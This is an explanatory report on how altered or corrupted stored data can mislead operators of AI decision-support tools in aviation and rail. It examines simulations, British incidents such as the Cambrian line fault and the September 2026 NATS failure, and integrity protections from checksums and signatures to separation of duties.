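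The pilots could separately check whether they were too high or too low by looking at lights beside the runway, but only late in the approach. Those who broke off the approach did so at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. Several said the attack would have been much harder to identify in poor visibility.

The other two attacks triggered false alarms. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, 20 pilots abandoned the first landing. Seven of the ten who carried on had recognised the alarm as false. The false collision warnings were more disruptive. Pilots typically followed four or five instructions to climb or descend before reducing the system's sensitivity, even though most eventually realised the other aircraft did not exist. They had little choice under their procedures, since ignoring a genuine warning could be fatal.

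Twelve pilots eventually switched off the ground-proximity system and 11 switched off the collision-avoidance system, together 38% of the 60 cases involving the two alarms. False information can therefore do harm even after the operator recognizes it as false, because the operator may respond by disabling an independent safety layer.

The pilots knew they were in a study of cyberattacks, though not what the attacks would be or when they would happen. That probably made them more suspicious than on an ordinary flight. But they flew without a second pilot, who might have helped diagnose the problem. *Safety vs. Security* also describes earlier tests of attacks on navigation and flight management systems, in which pilots noticed most of the attacks during the flight but missed some.

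Physical cues also helped in the take-off incidents. At Montego Bay, the captain was surprised by how quickly the first officer called out successive speeds. The aircraft then felt wrong as he raised the nose, so he applied full thrust. At Manchester, the captain noticed sluggish acceleration and delayed the call for the speed beyond which the crew could not safely abort. Both crews got airborne, but they noticed the problem only on the runway, where they had seconds to react. After take-off, the Montego Bay crew compared their figures with the operating manual and found large differences. The same comparison before departure would have exposed the error at no risk.

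How well operators catch wrong recommendations probably depends heavily on their job. Local air traffic managers and train dispatchers can often compare the system's advice with what they see around them. A maintenance planner has more time to check but probably less reason to, because there may be nothing to contradict a false repair record until the part starts to fail.

### Showing options, sources and recent changes

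Designers can give operators better reasons to accept or reject advice by changing what they see. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. It shows several possible actions, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. They argue that this makes better use of the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool. This is a plausible argument from a neighbouring industry, but the paper sets out a framework and does not measure how well operators catch false data.

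In the junction example, a tool that only recommends holding train A gives the dispatcher little basis for questioning it. If the tool also shows that holding A would cause 800 passenger-minutes of delay and holding B would cause 810, the dispatcher can see that the decision is very close and depends on the passenger loads. A dispatcher who knows that train B usually carries fewer people than the tool assumes might then choose differently.

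If an attacker deleted a speed restriction, the display would list a third option in which train A runs through at full speed and nobody waits. A dispatcher who remembered the restriction from the previous shift would object, but one who did not would see the third option as clearly the best, based only on information from the altered database. Showing more options helps operators use what they know, but it does not give them independent information.

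Displaying the age and source of important data could help more against this kind of attack. If the screen showed that somebody had removed the speed restriction at 2.14 that morning, the dispatcher could ask the track engineers whether they had finished the repair. EGHD's position paper *Human dimension aspects in ensuring a cyber-secure ATM environment* (2024) recommends interfaces that show operators system changes and potential risks. EGHD, a European expert group on the people who run air traffic management, based the paper on its members' experience and did not report tests of such displays.

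The usefulness of change notes would depend on which changes they highlight. Temporary speed restrictions change all the time, so operators would soon ignore notes on every change. Runway lengths hardly ever change, so a value entered yesterday deserves attention. A tool could also rerun its calculation without the latest edits and alert the operator only if the recommendation changes. That would reduce needless challenges, which is necessary given the base-rate calculation. However, an insider's edit might still look routine, and an intruder who can alter both the record and its edit history could make a false value look trustworthy.

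### Asking for a judgement first

Another remedy is to ask operators for their own judgement before they see the advice. This makes them think about the problem independently, and a large disagreement with the advice gives them a concrete reason to check.

The ATSB review cites a 2008 study of take-off errors by the Laboratory of Applied Anthropology in Paris, which found that pilots who do not keep typical weights and speeds in mind have trouble recognising an implausible figure. The laboratory suggested that pilots form a rough expectation of these values. In the review's example, a Boeing 747 weighs about 190 tonnes empty and carries 45 tonnes of load and 115 tonnes of fuel, so its take-off weight should be about 350 tonnes. The pilot can then estimate the take-off speeds and compare them with the calculated ones.

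An estimate like this would probably have exposed the missing 100 tonnes at Melbourne, but not a five-tonne error or a false load figure that the pilot used to make the estimate. It has the same limit in dispatching, where 20 extra passengers were enough to change the recommendation in the junction example.

This method also takes time. Thirty seconds of thought before each of 200 recommendations would take up 100 minutes of a shift, which would cancel much of the tool's benefit. Operators could reasonably use it for a few decisions with serious consequences, such as take-off calculations or returning a damaged track to full speed, but it is hard to justify for routine choices between two slightly late trains.

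### Training controllers to recognise attacks

Few controllers have practised dealing with false data. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-day trial with eight experienced Swedish controllers at the Malmö control centre, using an attack simulator from Linköping University. None had been trained specifically for cyberattacks on air traffic management. The attacks involved ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their position, so the trial also tested false live data rather than altered records.

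Each controller completed three 25-minute runs, the first for practice. Before the second run they had a short briefing on the types of attack, and before the third they watched an animated explanation of how the attacks would appear. Aircraft might ignore instructions, report false heights and speeds, stop in mid-air, send false emergency codes, turn without permission, or appear twice.

A correct identification within one minute scored 100 points, and slower ones scored less. A wrong answer, or no answer within eight minutes, scored minus 100. The researchers then adjusted each score for the attack's difficulty and divided the total by the number of attacks.

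The average score per attack rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third, and seven of the eight controllers improved. The improvement was statistically significant, but no controller achieved a positive score in either run. A controller could lose at most 100 points for a single mistake, so an average of −391 seems to require several wrong answers for every real attack. If so, the controllers made many needless challenges as well as missing attacks, though the paper does not report these two kinds of error separately.

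The trial had no control group, and Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could have come from the video, repeated practice, or both. The simulated attacks also differed from run to run, and the controllers had to type their instructions instead of speaking to pilots by radio. The trial is encouraging evidence that controllers can improve in a simulator within half a day, but it does not show how much they would remember months later or whether they would recognise an attack during normal work.

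The frequency of the attacks is a larger obstacle. Each aircraft in the simulator had a 30% or 40% chance of being part of an attack. At 30%, a controller who needlessly challenged 2% of genuine aircraft and caught half of the attacks would make about 11 correct challenges for each needless one. If only one aircraft in 10,000 were part of an attack, the same controller would make 400 needless challenges for each correct one. Training can teach people what an attack looks like, but a simulator with frequent attacks cannot prepare them for years without one. One participant said it was hard to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never occurs.

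The six attacks also made aircraft behave strangely on the screen, which an altered airport capacity or maintenance date would not do. Training for attacks on stored data would have to focus on which records matter most, which sources are truly independent, and when a discrepancy justifies a phone call.

In Smith and colleagues' study, 28 of the 30 pilots said simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable, although they may have been more positive because they were speaking to the experimenter. Some warned that badly designed training could teach pilots to ignore or distrust systems that are nearly always right.

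Operators also need to know what to do when they suspect a recommendation is wrong. EGHD reports that air traffic organisations' procedures for system outages do not fully cover attacks, so staff may be unsure how to act. Safety staff want to keep the service running, technical staff want to isolate the fault, and security staff want to preserve evidence. The group recommends that controllers and technicians help write the procedures and then practise them. If a dispatcher suspects that a speed restriction is missing from the database, a useful procedure would name someone who can confirm the state of the track without consulting that database, and would let the dispatcher keep the train at the lower speed until that person answers.

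## Effects on safety and on delays

Once an operator has accepted a wrong recommendation, the outcome depends on what the false record describes and on what else could prevent an accident. Often the result is only a delay. Sometimes, without anyone on board noticing, the error reduces the safety margin, which is the spare time, distance, fuel or thrust that stops an ordinary problem from becoming an accident.

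There is no confirmed attack on an AI transport tool to study, so the best evidence comes from a simulation of altered flight plans and from three failures in Britain. The failures were not attacks and did not involve AI advice, but in each one, false or missing data reached people or equipment that relied on it.

### From a false capacity figure to a queue

In the airport example, the true capacity is 30 arrivals an hour, the altered record shows 40, and the traffic manager has accepted the advice to change nothing. Suppose 38 aircraft arrive at even intervals between five and six o'clock, and 25 an hour after that.

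- By six o'clock the runway has taken 30 aircraft and eight are waiting. One that arrives at that moment waits 8/30 of an hour, or 16 minutes.
- After six, the airport can take five more aircraft an hour than arrive, so the queue takes another 8/5 hours, or 1 hour 36 minutes, to clear.
- The queue averages four aircraft throughout, so the total waiting time is 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 hours.

Most of this waiting would have happened even with a correct record, because the runway cannot take more than 30 aircraft an hour. But the software would have recommended holding some flights at their departure airports, where aircraft waiting at the gate burn little or no fuel. With the false record, those flights wait in the air instead, where they burn fuel and take up controllers' attention.

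Even the aircraft queuing in the air should land safely. Airliners carry a final reserve, enough fuel to circle for 30 minutes at low altitude, and crews plan to land without using it. A crew that runs short of fuel for waiting diverts to another airport. The fuel gauges do not depend on the airport's capacity record, so pilots can still see the shortage when that record is false.

### Which protections are independent

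A protection that does not rely on the recommendation can still rely on the altered record. The table shows what some of the main protections need.

| Protection | What it prevents | Stored data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Railway interlocking | Trains getting conflicting routes | Track layout and signalling rules, which engineers seldom change |
| Train protection equipment | Trains going too fast or too far | Speed limits, on some lines including temporary ones |
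| Controllers using radar and radio | Aircraft coming too close | Flight plans help, but controllers can work with less traffic when some are missing |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance system | Mid-air collisions | No flight plans; it uses radio replies from nearby aircraft |
| Modern ground-proximity warning system | Flying into the ground | A stored map of terrain and airports |
| Fuel reserve | Running out of fuel | The planned route and cruising height, used to decide how much fuel to load |

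The interlocking and the collision-avoidance system are largely independent of the records that a decision-support tool uses. Train protection and ground-proximity warnings are less independent, because each compares a vehicle's real movement with a stored limit or map. If the stored value is wrong, the equipment can give no warning even when it is working correctly.

Take-off has weaker protection. Most airliners have no system that warns the crew during the take-off run that the aircraft is accelerating too slowly for the runway. The pilots at Montego Bay and Manchester had to sense the slow acceleration themselves.

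### Altered flight levels in the ARIEL simulation

The Air Traffic Resilience (ARIEL) project simulated what would happen if someone changed flight plans after airlines had filed them. In Europe, an airline sends its plan to a central system, which checks it and copies it to the air traffic control units along the route. The researchers assumed that an attacker, probably with an insider's help, could alter the copies sent to controllers, while the pilots' own plan stayed correct. The results cover only the consequences of such an attack, because the project did not test whether anyone could break into the real system.

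The simulation used flight plans for 10,243 aircraft over Germany on 10 September 2008, one of the busiest days there before 2016. TrafficSim, a simulator from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), calculated each aircraft's path, flying time and fuel use, first without an attack and then with one.

In the first attack, the altered plans lowered the cruising height to about 25,000 feet for every flight using an airway between London and Frankfurt. Transatlantic flights could not have crossed the ocean that low, so the lower height applied to them only from 500 nautical miles before a point in Belgium. Jets burn more fuel in the denser air at lower heights, but the crews had loaded fuel for the original height.

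In total, the affected flights burned an extra 1,073 tonnes of fuel. Most would have used up their diversion fuel (the final reserve plus enough to reach an airport 150 nautical miles away) before arriving. Of the flights from European airports that crossed Germany without landing there, 138 (45%) would have used even the final reserve and so would have had to divert. Flying lower also moved traffic into different blocks of airspace, where the number of conflicts between aircraft rose significantly.

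The second attack made a fictional airline's 450 flights within Europe fly lower. The average delay was about five minutes, which an airline might attribute to an ordinary bad day. The more serious effect, which the delay figures alone would not have shown, was that at least 15 flights would have had to divert to avoid landing with less than their final reserve fuel.

These are worst cases because the simulation contained no people and assumed that controllers refused every request to climb and that crews stayed low for the whole cruise. Real pilots would see the mismatch with their own plan, ask for a higher level and watch their fuel, and the researchers thought the full scenario unlikely. But a controller might not find the lower level suspicious, since rules already kept some flights on that airway low, including those from Heathrow to Frankfurt. The result would probably be extra radio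 calls, some wasted fuel and a few diversions.

A single diversion is routine, but 138 aircraft diverting on the same day would compete for runways and parking stands at other airports. The simulation did not include this effect.

### Deleted flight plans at Munich

The project also deleted flight plans shortly before departure from Munich. This attack is easy to notice, because a crew asking to start the engines learns that air traffic control has no plan for the flight. The airline then has to file a new plan, which the project's experts estimated would delay start-up by 10 to 20 minutes.

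In one test, the attacker deleted four of the seven flight plans for a rush of departures between 6.38 and 6.48 in the morning. The simulation delayed those flights by 15, 16, 17 and 18 minutes, a total of 66 minutes. Fitting them back in among other traffic raised the total delay to 4 hours 20 minutes, about four times as much. The longest departure delay was 19 minutes, and no arrival was more than about four minutes late. The runway took more than four hours to return to its normal schedule.

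In a second test, the attacker deleted five of the nine flight plans in a busy period starting at 11.28. Across 100 runs with random refiling times, the total delay averaged 4 hours 4 minutes, but the schedule recovered in less than two hours. The runway was almost full from six o'clock until noon, so delays from the earlier attack passed from one flight to the next, while the later attack was soon followed by a quieter period with spare capacity. An attacker who knew the timetable would therefore do more damage by deleting four plans during a long busy period than by deleting five shortly before a quiet one.

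The deletions caused delay but posed little danger, because aircraft could not take off without a plan. The altered heights caused a smaller average delay per flight but a much larger loss of safety margin, because flights could continue. The British failures follow a similar pattern.

### Vanished speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian line in Wales has no conventional lineside signals on the section concerned. A computer sends each train permission to proceed and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the driver's cab. The train's protection equipment enforces the limits.

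On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted automatically and stopped sending temporary speed restrictions. The signallers' screen wrongly showed that the restrictions were still loaded. Four trains ran without them the next morning, according to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the temporary limit was 30 km/h. The fault was discovered after a driver reported that a restriction was missing from his display.

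The speed limit was meant to give people enough time to cross. If someone at a crossing can first see a train at a hypothetical distance of 200 metres, they have 24 seconds before it reaches them at 30 km/h, but 9 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, though that depended partly on who happened to be using the crossing.

The invented junction example did not establish whether a train would speed over defective track if somebody deleted the restriction. On the Cambrian line, the driver's screen and the protection equipment got their limits from the same source, so the equipment could not correct the error. The fault removed the protection that the speed limit gave people on the crossing, but it did not affect the logic that keeps trains on separate routes.

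The signallers could not have found the error from their screen. The driver noticed it because he remembered the missing restriction, and a driver new to the route might not have. An attacker who caused the same failure would also benefit from the misleading screen. But the software fault removed every temporary restriction at once, which made it easier to notice than the deletion of a single, recently imposed one.

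### Women counted as children

In July 2020 a Boeing 737 operated by the British airline TUI left Birmingham for Majorca over 1.2 tonnes heavier than its paperwork showed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the error to the airline's reservation system, which treated female passengers with the title "Miss" as children. It gave 38 women a standard weight of 35 kg each instead of 69 kg. Programmers had set up the system in a country where "Miss" normally means a girl and "Ms" a woman.

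The captain noticed that the load sheet listed 65 children, not the 29 he expected from the flight plan. He thought the figure was high but plausible, because passenger numbers had been changing at short notice during the pandemic. Two other flights from Britain also left with wrong load sheets that day.

The take-off thrust was slightly lower than it should have been, and investigators concluded that the error had not compromised the safe operation of the aircraft. The missing weight was about 2% of a loaded 737's weight, and take-off calculations include a margin for small errors. At Melbourne in 2009, the missing 100 tonnes were more than a quarter of the aircraft's weight, and the tail hit the runway.

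No independent safeguard stopped the 2020 error, which was harmless because it was small. Its cause also limited its size. Even if misclassified women had filled all 189 seats that this type of 737 can hold, the error would have been about 6.4 tonnes. An attacker who could alter the total weight directly would not have this limit, although the pilots would be more likely to notice a larger error.

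### Britain's corrupted flight data in September 2026

The failure on 8 September 2026 was far more visible. NATS (2026), Britain's main air traffic control provider, describes in its preliminary report a fault in the National Airspace System, the core database of flight plans and flight data that many of its control systems rely on. NATS found no evidence of an attack and attributed the fault to a previously unknown defect in old software.

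Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* explains how the failure happened. At 10.00 the system received a valid manual request for a squawk code, the number that lets controllers match an aircraft on radar to its flight plan. A more urgent message arrived while the software was partway through updating a value, so the software paused the request. Because of the defect, the software did not resume the request correctly and produced corrupted data, which affected some later updates. If the message had arrived one millisecond earlier or later, the update would have finished normally.

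At 10.02 this system lost its connection to the London Area Control centre, which handles flights mainly above 24,500 feet over England and Wales. The connection came back after 45 seconds, and engineers logged the event and found no hardware fault. The corruption caused its main damage later. *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a timeline from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of major computer incidents. On that timeline, NATS stopped all UK departures at 12.45, lost the automated connection at 13.32 and then declared a major incident. NATS says its chief executive had already told officials of a major incident at 13.25, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

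The dropped connection was a deliberate protection, which NATS describes as one of many layers designed to contain a serious problem when the system detects one. Controllers lost some flight data but could still see aircraft on radar and speak to the pilots. They had to manually arrange the transfer of aircraft to neighbouring control units, a task software normally does. This increased their workload, so NATS cut the number of aircraft allowed into each controller's airspace.

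Because the cuts limited departures, more aircraft were landing than leaving, and airports filled up until some flights already in the air had to divert. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, almost a quarter fewer than the expected total of about 8,000.

Lacsina reports in *A millisecond software glitch led to more than 2,000 cancelled UK flights* that the restrictions lasted about six hours and the passenger backlog more than two days. The analytics company Cirium counted 1,746 cancellations on 8 September and 399 the next day. Airlines UK, a trade association, put the number of passengers affected at more than 330,000. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates 450,000, counting those whose flights were cancelled or delayed by more than two hours.

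Muncaster reports that the centre put the cost to the UK economy at about £33 million, possibly as high as £42 million. Including overseas airlines could raise it to £76 million. Airlines and other organisations, rather than NATS, bore almost all of this cost, which may weaken the incentive for the organisation that holds the data to invest in protecting it better.

NATS says that it kept all aircraft safe. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander said she was pleased that passengers had been protected, but wanted to know why nobody had found the defect earlier, according to ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026). She asked the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, to check NATS's findings independently. Its first report is due by the end of January 2027 and its final one by 8 March, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports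 NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026). Until then, most public information about the causes comes from NATS, which is responsible for the system.

### The price of stopping and of carrying on

In the NATS failure, the system detected the corruption and capacity fell. On the Cambrian line and in the 2020 weight error, trains and aircraft kept running normally, but with a reduced safety margin. The effects differed because staff who know that data are wrong can slow down or stop, which causes delays, while those who do not know carry on at normal speed with less protection than they think they have.

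NATS had made the same trade between safety and delay in August 2023, when its software for receiving flight plans could not process one of them and both the main system and its backup shut themselves down. CIR Magazine's *NATS report details cause of air traffic control incident* explains that the software could not safely reject the plan without knowing the consequences, and that letting it through risked giving controllers false safety-critical information. The software had handled more than 15 million plans in five years without this problem. Staff had to find and remove the data responsible, then test the system before restarting it.

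Stopping was sensible in both cases, but it lets an attacker cause disruption by sending a value that the system recognises as dangerous. This may do more damage than a subtle false value that operators believe, because the system will stop. In 2023 the backup gave no protection because it received the same plan and stopped too.

Detection also takes time. On 8 September the first dropped connection was a sign of trouble, but NATS did not stop departures until more than two and a half hours later, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre's timeline. An organisation can therefore be harmed twice, first by running on bad data and then by stopping.

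The comparison rests on only a few cases, and similar errors that did no visible harm may never reach an investigator.

### Can altered data cause an accident?

People who run transport systems tend to argue that independent layers of protection limit the harm to delays. The FAA made a version of this argument about SMART. Security researchers such as Lomas worry more about the data those layers rely on. If a runway length, an aircraft's weight or a speed limit is false, equipment or people can follow the rules and still do something dangerous.

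The NATS failure supports the first view. Radar, radio and a cut in traffic were enough to keep aircraft apart after controllers lost some of their flight data. But the corruption was detected, and controllers knew that they had to slow traffic down, so the failure is weaker evidence of what would happen if they believed a false value. Even then, radar and collision-avoidance equipment would give real protection against collisions, because neither takes an aircraft's position from its flight plan.

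The Cambrian failure is strong evidence for the second view. The train protection equipment was working, but it no longer had the right limit to enforce. It would have been an independent layer of protection against many other faults, but not against this one. The bound of 2*e* on losses from wrong costs does not apply here, because it assumes that the limits are correct.

The 2020 weight error lies between the two. The calculation used a false weight and nobody stopped the take-off, which supports the researchers' concern. But the built-in margin was large enough that the error had almost no practical effect. The Melbourne accident shows that the margin has a limit, and Pen Test Partners' test with the Heathrow runway shows that an attacker could aim for a value beyond it.

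The ARIEL results are harder to classify. The altered flight plans reduced fuel margins, which could lead to emergencies, but the crews' own plans and fuel gauges were unaffected. Competent pilots would probably avoid most of the danger, and the main effects would be diversions and delays. This supports the first view if crews notice the problem while they still have enough fuel to reach a suitable airport.

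Both sides therefore seem right, but about different records. False data about train order, airport capacity or passenger loads will mostly cause delay, because interlocking, radar and fuel gauges work without those figures. An accident can result if the false data concern runway length, aircraft weight or a temporary speed limit, because the next protection may use the same figure or have only seconds to act. Asking which protections would still work if a particular record were wrong is more useful than asking whether transport in general has enough of them.

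Describing the effect as "only delay" can also understate the harm. Delays on the scale of 8 September cost tens of millions of pounds, and an attacker who wanted disruption would count that as a success. Delays can put pressure on safety too, by creating extra manual work, crowding airports and forcing aircraft to divert. Controllers managed that pressure by accepting far fewer flights, which is why keeping flights safe was so expensive.

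The same test applies to maintenance records, although none of these cases involved them. Many railways have trackside detectors that measure the temperature of passing wheel bearings and do not rely on the maintenance database. If a false entry lists a worn bearing as new, a detector may still catch it when it overheats. By then the railway may have to stop the train immediately, whereas an inspection could have found the wear while the train was in the depot.

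## Protecting stored records against unauthorised change

A trackside detector or a fuel gauge helps only after a false record has affected a decision. An organisation can act earlier by making records harder to change without authority and by checking them for changes before software uses them. Aviation has detailed rules on this, but many suit accidental errors better than attacks.

### Routine, essential and critical data

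The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sorts aeronautical data into three classes by what could happen if an aircraft used a corrupted value. Its *Aeronautical Information Management* (2018) defines the classes, and its *Aeronautical Information Services* (2018) sets the duties for each. Older editions of the standard also set a tolerated corruption rate for each class.

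| Class | Chance that using corrupted data would put a flight at severe risk | Former tolerated rate | Current duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | Avoid corruption during processing |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | Ensure that no corruption occurs at any stage, with extra measures as needed |
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | Ensure that no corruption occurs at any stage, with additional assurance processes |

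The current definitions of the integrity classifications contain no rates. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 37 to Annex 15* (2013) lists these classifications among the subjects it revised. Under the old critical rate, a database of 100,000 critical values could have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a corrupted one. That is a sensible target for accidental corruption, but it is of little use against someone who deliberately changes a particular runway length.

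The classes consider only the danger to aircraft, so a false airport capacity figure would probably rank low even if it delayed many flights. ICAO's minimum list of data includes runways, routes, obstacles and terrain, but not crew lists or maintenance records. Other transport organisations could still apply the idea by spending most on protecting the records whose corruption would do the most harm.

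### Checksums and accidental errors

The usual protection against accidental corruption is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). Software calculates a short check value from the data and stores the two together. Later it repeats the calculation, and a different result means the data or the check value has changed.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects changes to data using a method similar to ordinary division. For example, dividing a Heathrow runway's length of 3,658 metres by 97 leaves a remainder of 69, so the software stores 3,658 and 69. If a fault changes the length to 3,659, the next check gives a remainder of 70, which doesn't match the stored 69, and the software reports an error. A real CRC treats the whole file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern using simplified arithmetic, and stores the remainder, which is often 32 bits long.

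A 32-bit remainder has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching its old check value. If faults scrambled one file in 1,000, about one file in 4.3 trillion would be corrupted without being detected. That rate is about 43,000 times lower than the old limit for critical data.

Performance also depends on the kind of error and the choice of check. In a report for the FAA, *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data Integrity*, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) found that CRCs often detect errors much better than simpler checksums. A well-chosen CRC catches every error that affects fewer than a certain number of bits. But they also found that some published standards contain poor or incorrect advice, and that engineers often copy a weak method because others use it.

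Its analysis assumes that faults change digits at random, but an attacker has no reason to do so. Someone who changes the runway length to 4,658 metres can divide by 97, get a remainder of 2, and store that as the new check value. Even an attacker who cannot change the stored remainder could choose 4,628 metres, which leaves the original remainder of 69. A real CRC has the same two weaknesses, because the method is public and uses no secret.

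A CRC also does not detect errors that occur before the software calculates it. If a clerk types the wrong capacity, the CRC will match the wrong number and the check will pass.

ICAO's standard requires digital error detection "during the transmission and/or storage" of aeronautical data, which seems to let a national service protect only one of the two. Countries must follow the standard or notify ICAO that they do not. The accompanying procedures also recommend cryptographic methods, including hashes, keyed codes and digital certificates, but do not require them, so a service could apparently meet the binding rule on error detection with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) alone.

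### Hashes, keyed codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a longer check value, typically 256 binary digits, from a function that makes it impractical to find a second record with the same hash. This prevents an attacker from choosing a false figure, such as 4,628 metres, that keeps the check value the same. Anyone can still calculate a new hash for a false record, so the defender needs a trustworthy copy of the original hash. If the hash is stored in the same database as the record, an intruder can replace both.

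A keyed code, or message authentication code, adds a secret key to the calculation. An intruder who can edit the database but does not have the key cannot produce a valid code for a false value. But everyone who checks the code needs the same key. If an airline puts one key on 300 pilots' tablets, a thief who extracts it from one tablet could create a false runway database that the other 299 would accept.

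Digital signatures solve this problem with two related keys. The publisher signs the database with a private key, and the tablets check the signature with a public key that cannot create new signatures. A thief who steals one tablet therefore cannot use anything on it to deceive the others. But the thief may be able to replace the public key or disable the check on the stolen tablet itself, much as Pen Test Partners' testers bypassed the integrity check on Lufthansa's charts.

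The publisher has to keep the private key secret, ideally in separate hardware. The airline also needs to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. It can check this with a digital certificate, in which a trusted third party signs a statement linking the key to its owner. If someone steals the private key, the publisher must be able to cancel it and tell every tablet to stop accepting signatures made with it.

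Signing each record separately also fails to show whether a record has been deleted or replaced with an older version. Suppose a railway has 40 signed speed restrictions and an attacker deletes one. The other 39 signatures are still valid, so checking them does not reveal the deletion. An attacker could also replace a record with last week's version, which would pass the check because its signature is genuine.

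The railway can close both gaps by signing the whole list together with an issue number and an expiry time. Equipment that receives the list should treat a missing list as an error, not as a list with no restrictions. That rule might have exposed the Cambrian line fault sooner, because the signalling computer had stopped sending the temporary restrictions altogether.

### One record among 1,024

If a whole database has a single signature, a device that needs only one record must download all of them to check the signature. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the records' hashes in pairs.

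Suppose a database has 1,024 records. The publisher hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512 new hashes. Repeating the process halves the number of hashes each time until only one is left. The publisher signs this last hash, called the root. Changing any record changes its own hash, the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

A dispatcher's computer can then verify one speed restriction as follows:

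1. It hashes the restriction.
2. The database supplies the hash of the neighbouring record. The computer joins the two and hashes the result, which now covers two records.
3. The database supplies a hash covering the next two records, and the computer combines it in the same way to cover four.
4. After ten such steps the result covers all 1,024 records, because 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024.
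5. The computer compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the restriction is the one the publisher signed.

The database has to supply only ten hashes, or 320 bytes, instead of the other 1,023 records. For about a million records, it would supply 20 hashes. When one of the 1,024 records changes, the publisher recalculates 11 hashes and signs the new root.

The tree can also show that a record does not exist. If the publisher sorts the restrictions by their position on the line, the database can supply the entries on either side of a stretch of track and prove that nothing lies between them. This matters when a dispatcher's software reports no restriction ahead. However, the proof relies on the signed root being correct, so an attacker who persuades the publisher to sign a new list without a restriction will have a valid proof of its absence.

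### Logs and provenance records

Some people have to change records as part of their work, so an organisation also needs a provenance record, which is a history of who changed what. ICAO requires national services to keep aeronautical data traceable for as long as it is in use. The record must include at least the organisations that created, sent or altered the data, what they did, and when. That might lead an investigator to the right department, but tracing an insider requires a person's name.

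An append-only log makes it harder for an intruder to rewrite the history of a record. Each new entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

A hash chain alone does not protect a log from an intruder who can recalculate the hashes. If an intruder alters entry 500 in a log of 2,000, recalculating the hashes of the 1,500 entries after it takes much less than a second. The organisation therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody outside the intruder's reach, such as a regulator or another company. If it does so every hour, an intruder can secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last copy.

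A log cannot stop a false entry or record an edit that bypasses it. Staff can detect such an edit by rebuilding the database from the log and comparing the result with the current database. The log also keeps the old value, which helps them find and undo the change.

The methods depend on different secrets and safe copies:

| Method | Who could make a false record pass the check | What the organisation must protect |
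|---|---|---|
| CRC | Anyone who can edit the record | A CRC uses no secret |
| Hash | Anyone who can also replace the original hash | A separate copy of the original hash |
| Keyed code | Anyone with the shared key | The key on every machine that checks |
| Digital signature | Anyone with the private key | The private key, and the link between public key and owner |
| Append-only log | Anyone who can also replace the outside copy of the latest hash | That outside copy |

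### Insiders and the Clark-Wilson model

An insider may have both a valid account and a valid signing key. *Data Manipulation* (2023), a short entry in the European Space Agency's catalogue of attacks on space systems, recommends encryption, access control and integrity checks to protect stored data from alteration. It also says that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate this attack, because the attack abuses the system's own features. An insider who enters a false repair date through the ordinary editing screen fits this description.

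The best-known approach is the Clark-Wilson model. David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, a security specialist at an accounting firm, adapted it in 1987 from the accounting methods that businesses used against fraud. In this model, people can change protected records only through approved programs, each of which makes only a permitted kind of change. The system lists which person may run which program on which records, and it logs every use.

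The second part of the model is separation of duties, which means that no one person can complete a sensitive change alone. The person who approves the programs should not be able to run them either. A railway might remove a temporary speed restriction like this:

1. A track engineer enters the repair and the inspection reference, then signs the entry.
2. The program checks that the restriction exists and that the engineer may work on that line.
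3. A second person, who took no part in the repair, confirms the inspection and signs.
4. The program removes the restriction and adds both names to the log.

The model also includes regular checks that the records still agree with one another. If the railway had 42 restrictions in the morning, imposed five and lifted three, it should have 44. If the database contains 43, somebody probably removed one without using the program.

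It makes sense to require two signatures to lift a speed restriction, but one should be enough to impose it, because waiting for a second person could leave trains running over a defect at normal speed. An attacker could exploit this to impose false restrictions and cause delays, but that seems acceptable here because trains would run too slowly rather than too fast.

Separation of duties can fail if the two people collude, and in the port cases criminals bribed and threatened workers. It can also fail if the second person approves everything out of habit. If a control room makes 60 changes a day and a proper review takes two minutes, the reviews take two hours a day, and busy staff will be tempted to skip them. It is probably better to require a second approval only for a few dangerous changes.

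The model also depends on the system being able to distinguish between users. FlyCASS required no second approval before the researchers' fictional employee appeared on the crew list, but requiring one might not have helped, because an intruder who can log in without a valid password may also be able to approve the change from a second account. A database administrator who can edit the underlying tables can bypass the approved programs unless the signing keys and the outside copy of the log are beyond their control.

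### The 2025 guidance on AI data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which applies many of these methods to AI. Its intended readers include owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

The guidance recommends taking data from authoritative sources and recording its path through the AI system in a signed, append-only ledger. Organisations should use hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit. They should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. Signing revisions goes further than ICAO's minimum record because it ties each change to a person. The guidance also recommends storing a lasting change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old value. Before each training run, organisations should check the database's certificate.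 If the check fails, they should abandon the run and audit the whole database.

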